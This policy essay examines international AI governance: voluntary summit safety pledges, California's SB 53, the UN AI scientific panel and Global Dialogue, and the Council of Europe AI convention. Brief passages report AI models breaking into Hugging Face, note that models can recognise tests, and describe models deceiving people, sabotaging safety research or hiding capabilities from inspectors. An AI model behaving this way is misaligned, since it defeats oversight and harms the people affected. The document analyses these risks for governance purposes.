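Companies that missed the deadline faced only a bad grade and some unfriendly press. Mistral finished last of nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with an F. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalised open-source efforts, and that businesses using its open-weight models could build in the safety controls they needed. That may work for a bank installing a chatbot, but an extortionist would leave the controls out.

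Axios also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the seven expert graders share its concerns, so the grades deserve some caution. Whether a framework exists is a more straightforward question, and the institute and METR agree on the answer.

Other companies published frameworks and then weakened them. In February 2025 xAI released a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI also weakened its February promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances to "may notify". Google DeepMind changed its framework so that it could justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little risk compared with competitors'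 models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

Anthropic's policy is older than the Seoul commitments. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version to September 2023 and version 3.0 to February 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, and explained its reasons at length. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar promises, and some of the four companies had made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

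It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories said that their approaches might change, provided they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did so. But that clause covered how they would meet the commitments. The promise not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the threshold had no exception for a company whose rivals were pressing ahead. Making a pause depend on competitors weakens that promise, because companies under commercial pressure are the most likely to need a commitment without such an exception.

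### The scientific report and the safety institutes

Governments did better on a less demanding promise. At Bletchley Park they launched the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government described the report's purpose as giving policymakers worldwide a shared, science-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit, where governments resolved to support future editions. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

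The 2026 edition found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In those cases, an if-then rule worked roughly as its designers hoped. But the report does not recommend particular policies, and no government has to respond to its findings.

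The summits also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Ten members formed an international network in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack skills. Joint tests are useful groundwork for verification, because governments can hardly enforce a threshold if their testers disagree about whether a model has reached it.

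The institutes' names and purposes have changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which moved its work closer to the hospital case. A few months later the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither government asked its institute to examine how its own police or army uses AI.

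Governments' access to unreleased models has mostly depended on the companies' goodwill. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies promised pre-release access again in Seoul.

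### Why the summits don't check their own promises

No treaty or charter created the summit series, and it has no permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the guests, the agenda and the name of the event, then hands over to a government with different interests. No role continues from one summit to the next, so no one is responsible for asking Mistral for its framework. Instead, the Midas Project, METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have checked whether companies kept their promises, using public documents and whatever the companies choose to tell them.

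The one organised attempt at follow-up was a conference in November 2024, held by the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, where companies gave updates on their frameworks. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main forum for tracking these commitments, and argued that securing existing promises might matter more than making new ones. In Paris, governments merely noted the promises made at the earlier summits.

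In New Delhi, the companies agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both are reasonable aims, but neither deals with misuse or with the thresholds left unresolved since Seoul.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes replacing this improvised sequence with a more formal structure. Besides the two-track agenda, it covers how to choose hosts and participants, what kind of secretariat to have, how to set the agenda and how often to meet. Four of its authors also worked on the paper by Dennis and colleagues, which is more specific on some of these points. That paper suggests that a leading AI country and another country co-host each summit, which would keep frontier companies' home governments involved without shutting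 out everyone else. It also suggests choosing hosts two summits ahead and keeping summits six to nine months apart.

The gap between summits will grow from twelve months between Paris and New Delhi to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. But hosts are now known further in advance, with the United Arab Emirates already due to host the 2028 summit.

A secretariat could keep an official list of promises, ask every company for evidence and publish the answers before each summit. This would be monitoring, the fourth of the six powers. Publication would embarrass a company that ignored a request, but the secretariat could not order it to comply, and a government that wanted an upbeat summit might prefer not to fund the work. Meanwhile, companies have made new promises outside the summits, including a White House accord in September 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges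 from major frontier model developers* that in December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Did the promises lead to laws?

Critics call voluntary promises empty because companies can rewrite them when they become inconvenient, and there is plenty of evidence for this in the record since Seoul. Defenders reply that the promises created a practice that legislators could then make compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million if a company violates its own framework. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*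 (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for such frameworks.

The defenders are right that the laws adopted the companies' format. It is less clear how much credit the Seoul summit deserves, because Anthropic and a few others had published such policies before it. The summit did spread the practice to companies such as Amazon, Naver and Nvidia, which made it harder to argue that a legal duty to publish was unworkable.

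In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and the safeguards were meant to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

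Two years earlier, the accusation that OpenAI had broken its own rule would have threatened only its reputation. Under SB 53 it became an allegation of illegal conduct, which strengthens the defenders' case. But OpenAI wrote the rule itself, and its defence rested on the rule's unclear wording. A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less, since prosecutors can use precise commitments against them. The evidence on whether companies are promising less is mixed so far. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that four of them were weakening their promises to pause.

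The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. SB 53 requires only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, according to Fortune (2026), so the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a loss of control rather than misuse, but it showed how narrow California's AI law, SB 53, was. The incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the veto a mistake in an interview for Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On 29 September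 the California Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Some misuse can also go unreported under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a gang used a model to lock one hospital's records for a week, the harm would probably fall below that threshold, and the developer might have no duty under the law to report it.

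## What can the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue do?

The UN's process has been slower than the summits, but it is open to all 193 member states. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and recommended seven measures: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

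The advisory body put off the question of an international AI agency until the risks became more serious, but did not specify the level of risk at which states should create one.

On 22 September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create the scientific panel and start the dialogue, according to the panel's UN website. The Compact is a set of political commitments on digital technology, annexed to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. It is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over the details, which ended in August 2025.

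### What the resolution allows

On 26 August 2025, states adopted UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The four-page resolution established both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members. The Secretary-General recommends a list of people from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. He has to weigh expertise, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep disclosing them. Members serve in a personal capacity, so no government may formally instruct them. Guterres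 chose his list for the first panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The United States and China have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel synthesises existing research in an annual summary report and can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that a safeguard fails but may not recommend that governments require a better one. The General Assembly gave the panel no power to inspect models or demand records from companies or states. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

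The panel and the Dialogue cannot address military uses of AI, a limit that negotiators tightened during drafting. In a June 2025 draft on the United Nations website, they limited only the resolution itself to non-military AI. In the UN draft of 17 July, they extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and states kept that wording. The limit appears in the preamble, which usually gives background in UN resolutions, but the panel treats it as binding. Its 2026 report excludes autonomous weapons and all other military uses, including the malicious use of chemical and biological technology so far as it concerns the military.

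States set up the Dialogue "to discuss international cooperation", share experience and hold open discussions. The advisory body wanted it to meet twice a year, but it meets once, for up to two days, alongside another UN event. The resolution lists safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight and open-source models among its subjects, but doesn't mention misuse by name. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The Dialogue has no procedure for adopting declarations or rules.

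Neither body is guaranteed to continue. The General Assembly may decide whether to keep them when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

### The vote on the members

No state had forced a vote on creating the panel, but the United States asked for a vote in February 2026 on the 40 members Guterres proposed. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 UN members did not take part. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

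The American representative objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection is part of a wider American rejection of global AI governance.

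The charge of regulating is wrong as a description of the resolution, because the panel can't even recommend a regulation. It makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead. Findings that most governments accept could later become the grounds for rules, as many supporters hope. And two of the missions she wanted the UN to focus on, human rights and international security, cover most of the ways governments might misuse obedient AI.

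Other complaints concerned the panel's independence. Ukraine's representative supported the panel but abstained because of its Russian member, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain's representative voted in favour and asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution leaves nearly all of this to them.

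### What the panel reported in July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The members wrote that researchers had already documented criminals using AI to help with cyberattacks. They warned that advanced models might in future let novices commit fraud, break into computers, spread disinformation, manipulate markets or misuse biotechnology. Much of their evidence comes from cybersecurity. For example, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The members also thought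 poorer countries were especially exposed to misuse because they have fewer ways to limit the damage.

The panel's members were more guarded about biological and chemical attacks by non-state actors. Studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed for such an attack, but the members listed the size of the risk among the questions science can't yet settle.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private has the greatest ability to limit misuse, but the panel called even that ability "currently insufficient". It said developers of open-weight models have "almost none". The panel also found that no outsider checks developers' risk thresholds against a common standard, and that government experts mostly see the test results companies choose to share. Safeguards also work less well in languages with little digital text, a gap that an extortionist could exploit by switching languages.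 The panel took up this finding again in a November brief on building countries' capacity, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises.

The panel's central idea is an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time researchers have gathered it, the decisions may come too late. The panel gave several reasons for this dilemma. Models quickly reach near-perfect scores on researchers' tests, and sometimes they have seen the answers in training. Developers hold much of the relevant data. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. The members added that people could instruct a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer or a government could therefore order an obedient model to hide what it can do from an inspector.

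The panel's report was soon out of date. It cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November, METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Thematic briefs let the panel publish between its annual reports. On 21 September it published one on the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The brief came two months after the incident, which is fast for the UN. The incident was a loss of control, but the panel could assess a case of misuse in the same way. So far it has not announced a brief on misuse. The subjects planned in its July report include the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether governance instruments work.

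A brief on governance instruments would be useful. The panel's members counted more than 40 types, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found little evidence of what any of them achieves in practice.

### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By comparison, 28 countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting.

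Before the Geneva meeting, its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said in a statement published by the ITU that it should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The meeting resulted in an 18-page summary by Tammsaar and his Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, dated 8 September. The summary commits no government to anything, and nobody in Geneva signed anything comparable to the Charter.

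The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar observed. First, AI holds great promise but also has wide-ranging implications. Second, countries remain far apart in computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to catch up. Third, everyone involved must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

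Delegations would probably object to little of this. None of the four is about deliberate misuse, though the protection of children comes close, because people who use AI to make sexual images of children do so on purpose. The panel's report cites more than 8,000 such images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed in 2025. If the Dialogue ever produces a joint position on one kind of misuse, AI-made sexual images of children are the most likely subject.

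Beyond these four points, delegations raised many issues that others did not take up. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academic lawyers on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares the delegations' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The lawyers conclude that a rights-based approach divides states.

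That conclusion may be too strong. Japan signed both Seoul texts, which mention human rights, so its silence in Geneva is weak evidence of opposition. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it at the February vote. A bloc that large tends to leave out whatever some members dislike, and Uruguay then made the point in its own name. Still, a text that all 163 delegations could accept would probably have been closer to the bloc's statement than to Uruguay's.

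The lawyers also found that the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security. They thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, took up the role in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Unlike their predecessors, they must consult governments under the resolution to agree "common understandings" on the priority areas for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. These understandings would not be binding, but governments would have to negotiate them. They would take the Dialogue from discussion to the second of the six powers, agreeing on principles.

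### Is this a climate panel for AI?

Supporters of the scientific panel often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The UN's environment and weather agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and like the AI panel, it has to inform policy without prescribing it. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, draws on this history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He thinks the climate and biodiversity bodies show that governments can act together when a scientific body balances political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that a body loses its authority if it loses this balance.

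The IPCC's members are governments, which approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. The 40 experts on the UN's AI panel are responsible for their own text. They can publish in months, while a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, but governments can more easily ignore reports they haven't approved.

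Anyone studying misuse needs to know what people ask models to do and how often the safeguards fail, and developers hold most of that information. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Published reports on misuse can also change the behavior they describe, whereas carbon dioxide behaves the same way whatever scientists publish. A gang, for example, can change its methods once it learns how investigators catch people like it.

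The climate history is also less encouraging than it first appears. The 1992 convention set no binding national targets for cutting emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified, and global emissions are now far higher than when the IPCC began. The IPCC's reports gave governments a common account of the problem, which most now accept, but getting them to bear the cost of acting on it has been a separate and harder task.

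### Evidence before rules, or instead of them?

It makes sense to begin with evidence and a forum open to everyone, because governments that disagree about what models can do will struggle to agree on limits. The Seoul ministers could not agree on what level of capability makes a model too dangerous. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) press release on the panel's report, Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Most governments can't find out for themselves what models can do, and the panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

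Legitimacy also matters, because if the few countries that host AI companies wrote the rules alone, everyone else would have reason to suspect that the rules served those countries. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the Dialogue as a response to growing inequalities of power, and describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western governments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes the widening gap between the AI superpowers and other countries as central to the Geneva talks.

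Critics who think talk is replacing rules can cite the panel itself in support. If evidence tends to arrive after a decision is needed, a process that waits for evidence will usually be late. The panel's members also wrote that most of the instruments needed "already exist", and that the open question was how to apply them. Guterres told governments "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), but he could offer them only a dialogue the following week.

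The Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator", according to Joris de Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. He thinks the months before the Dialogue meets in New York will determine whether broad participation can lead to common political understanding.

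The timing so far supports the critics. In late 2023, the advisory body estimated that setting up scientific assessment would take at most a year, and negotiating norms and treaties at most three. The panel produced its first report less than a year after states passed the resolution, but two and a half years after the estimate, because governments took so long to agree to start. Had they started at once, negotiations on norms would be finishing about now. Negotiations have not begun in either body, and the most that governments could agree on in New York is a list of priorities.

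Missing evidence matters more for some misuses than for others. The facts about biological weapons are uncertain, so a trusted assessment could change what governments are willing to do. Governments that misuse AI for surveillance already know what they are doing and will learn nothing from another report. The resolution doesn't stop anyone from negotiating rules elsewhere in the meantime, so the Dialogue will displace rules only if governments use it as an excuse not to negotiate them, which some have an obvious motive to do.

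### The three test cases

Criminals attacking a hospital abroad are the easiest subject for both bodies, because no government openly defends them. The panel could publish a brief on such an attack, as it did for Hugging Face. The brief could explain how the gang got past the model's safeguards, or that the model had none because it was open-weight, and what other hospitals should fix. The panel would rely on whatever details the hospital, the police and the developer chose to release. At the Dialogue in New York, governments could prioritise the reporting of AI incidents and work towards a common format, which would help countries with few experts. Neither body could identify the gang, order a developer to close an account or make a state hand over a suspect.

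The panel's remit covers a government's use of AI to suppress its own citizens, as long as the police or an interior ministry runs the system. The panel has already reported that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations and gives them more control over society, but it named no government in that passage. It could cite published research on a particular country, but it has no means of investigating one, and the governments it might embarrass will vote on whether it continues. In the Dialogue, the accused government would take part as an equal. That government could also transfer the surveillance to military intelligence and argue that it was now outside the mandate.

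Both the panel and the Dialogue exclude military uses of AI, such as an army using it to choose targets. Other parts of the UN do discuss these uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York, the Secretary-General's first report on military AI, and informal exchanges that the General Assembly agreed to hold in 2026. It describes many of the conversations as still exploratory. The Security Council holds the binding powers over international security. The panel may still report how often a general-purpose model gets facts wrong or tells users what they want to hear. Those findings would be useful to an officer relying on the same model to pick targets, but the panel's members are not allowed to point out the connection.

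## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require, and who checks?

Governments have negotiated one binding international treaty on AI, and they did so outside the UN, through the Council of Europe. The Council is a Strasbourg-based organisation that ten states founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, but its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, along with others such as Britain, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. The other members expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

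The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, on which every member state has a seat, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The Council of Europe describes this one as the first legally binding treaty in its field. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part, but China did not.

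In the preamble to the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the signatories express concern about "the misuse of artificial intelligence systems" and oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. No AI summit declaration has mentioned this use of AI. But a preamble only helps lawyers interpret a treaty, and the duties are in the articles.

### Public authorities and companies

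Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private firms working on their behalf, so a police force can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. Articles 4 and 5 require measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and to stop people using it to undermine courts, elections and other democratic institutions. Articles 7 to 12 add principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability.

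Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to carry all this out, so a government can rely on laws it already has. Under the explanatory report, administrative guidance and other non-binding measures also count. The report says the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights.

Parties have a looser duty when companies act on their own account. They must "address" the risks these companies create in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying its principles and duties to the companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore try to meet part of a binding duty by relying on company promises like those made in Seoul.

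Each party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the duties to companies directly, and the EU will apply them through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any.

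### Risk assessment and remedies

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after any major change.

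The convention doesn't ban any use of AI. Each party must "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and whether to ban them or take a milder measure.

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for people who suffer harm. Suppose a city's police use a model to decide whom to question, and it wrongly picks out a teacher. The police should have documented the system and how they use it. The teacher should be able to complain to a competent authority and to get enough information to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects human rights.

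A party owes these remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them, and in a form consistent with its own legal system. Authorities must give the affected person information only "where appropriate and applicable". If the police never tell the teacher that a model selected her, she may not know there is anything to contest.

### National security, defence and research

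Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether an agency or a company carries them out. This exemption comes with the understanding that such activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake. But it does not define national security or give any international body the job of checking a government's claim that it is at stake.

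The convention excludes national defence entirely. The exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949. According to the explanatory report, other international law still covers military AI.

The third exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore train a frontier model largely outside the convention, although the finished model should comply once people can use it.

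### Who checks?

Most of the checking takes place inside each country. Article 26 requires every party to set up or choose at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The article does not list these powers, so national law determines whether the body can, for example, enter a police data centre or fine a ministry.

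The international check is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The reports cover what a party has done about public authorities and companies. A party doesn't have to report how often it uses the national security exemption, or for what.

The conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how parties should interpret the convention. According to the explanatory report, these recommendations are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The conference has no inspectors and cannot demand documents. It has a limited ability to monitor, the fourth of the six powers an international body might have, and depends largely on what governments choose to report.

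Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. The conference can help them reach a friendly settlement but can't impose one. Individuals have no right to bring a complaint to it.

No international body can order a party to comply with the convention or fine it for refusing. The closest thing to a penalty is Article 23, which lets the conference restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe after a serious violation of its principles. Any party can withdraw with a little over three months' notice.

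### One ratification out of five

The convention is not in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify it before it takes effect, and so far only the EU has. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded that ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to another Council of Europe notice (2026), and the Dutch database shows no ratification since.

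The EU's ratification covers matters within the EU's powers in 27 countries, but it counts as only one ratification. It doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because the EU itself is not a member. None of the 27 has signed separately. Of the other 19 members, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. At least three of those 15 signatories must now ratify, plus one more signatory, member or not, for the convention to enter into force.

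Even if all four ratified this month, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because Article 30 adds a waiting period of just over three months. The first national reports would then be due by April 2029. This pace is not unusual for the Council of Europe. Its convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and came into force in July 2004.

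The United States and Britain both signed on the first day, but neither has ratified. For now, their only duty is the one every signatory has, not to defeat the treaty's purpose. China has not signed and currently can't, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft the convention may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite China to join, but only with the consent of every party.

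### How the text became weaker

The committee that drafted the convention started from a proposal by its chair, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The document was restricted, but the civil liberties group Statewatch put it online. The chair then prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as the basis for the negotiations. Governments had not agreed to either draft, so comparing them with the final convention shows only how far it fell short of the chair's opening proposals.

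| Subject | Chair's draft, June 2022 | Chair's draft, January 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Biometric identification by public authorities, social scoring and other undemocratic state uses | None, but national law must make bans possible | None; each party assesses the need |
| Companies | Within scope, like public authorities | Within scope, like public authorities | Each party chooses how to address the risks |
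| National security | No general exemption | No general exemption | Parties need not apply the convention |
| National defence | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope |
| Human review of AI decisions | A right | A right | Not in the articles |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration or the International Court of Justice, if both sides agree | The same | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
| National reports | None | None | Within two years, then periodically |

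The ban on biometric identification would have mattered most to a protester, because it would have stopped police from using AI to pick faces out of a crowd, with no exception for serious crime. The chair dropped it before the second draft, so the texts don't show which governments objected.

The national security exemption changed again late in the talks. In December 2023, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out four competing versions. Three covered only "essential" security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law, so a government that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption. The final text omits "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Negotiators also dropped a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers, who are often outsiders' only source of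 information about secret surveillance systems.

The duty on companies was the most contentious issue. Leaks and press commentary indicate that several states, chiefly the United States, didn't want the convention to apply directly to private firms, according to CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024), by an observer from the campaign group Global Partners Digital. The law scholar Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the convention covers public authorities and companies.

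Other changes strengthened the convention. The final text includes a duty to report, which appears in neither of the chair's drafts nor in the December text. Its preamble is also firmer about repression than the January 2023 draft, in which the parties only opposed "unlawful and irresponsible" uses of AI. The loss of arbitration matters less than it seems, because both sides would have had to agree to arbitrate.

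### Loopholes, or a first step?

Before governments settled the text, civil society organisations asked negotiators not to exempt national security or defence and not to turn established rights into mere "principles". The Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published their joint statement. After the signing, Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised the duty on companies as unclear and called the security clause a "blanket exemption".

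The criticism also came from inside the Council of Europe. Its assembly of national parliamentarians, PACE, welcomed the draft but had always wanted it to cover private actors. CAIDP, a research group that followed the talks, reports in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that the assembly also proposed limiting the security exemption and urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it.

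Defenders can reply that a framework convention is meant to be a beginning. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, and the drafters expected parties' approaches to companies to develop over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer is a good precedent. It contained few firm duties, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals.

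The AI convention could develop in the same way, but not easily. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a single government could block any change to the security exemption. A separate protocol would bind only the states that joined it, but a state that wanted to keep the exemption could stay out. The ozone negotiators also had a short list of chemicals to control and a few large manufacturers to deal with, whereas governments that use AI for surveillance would have to agree to restrict themselves.

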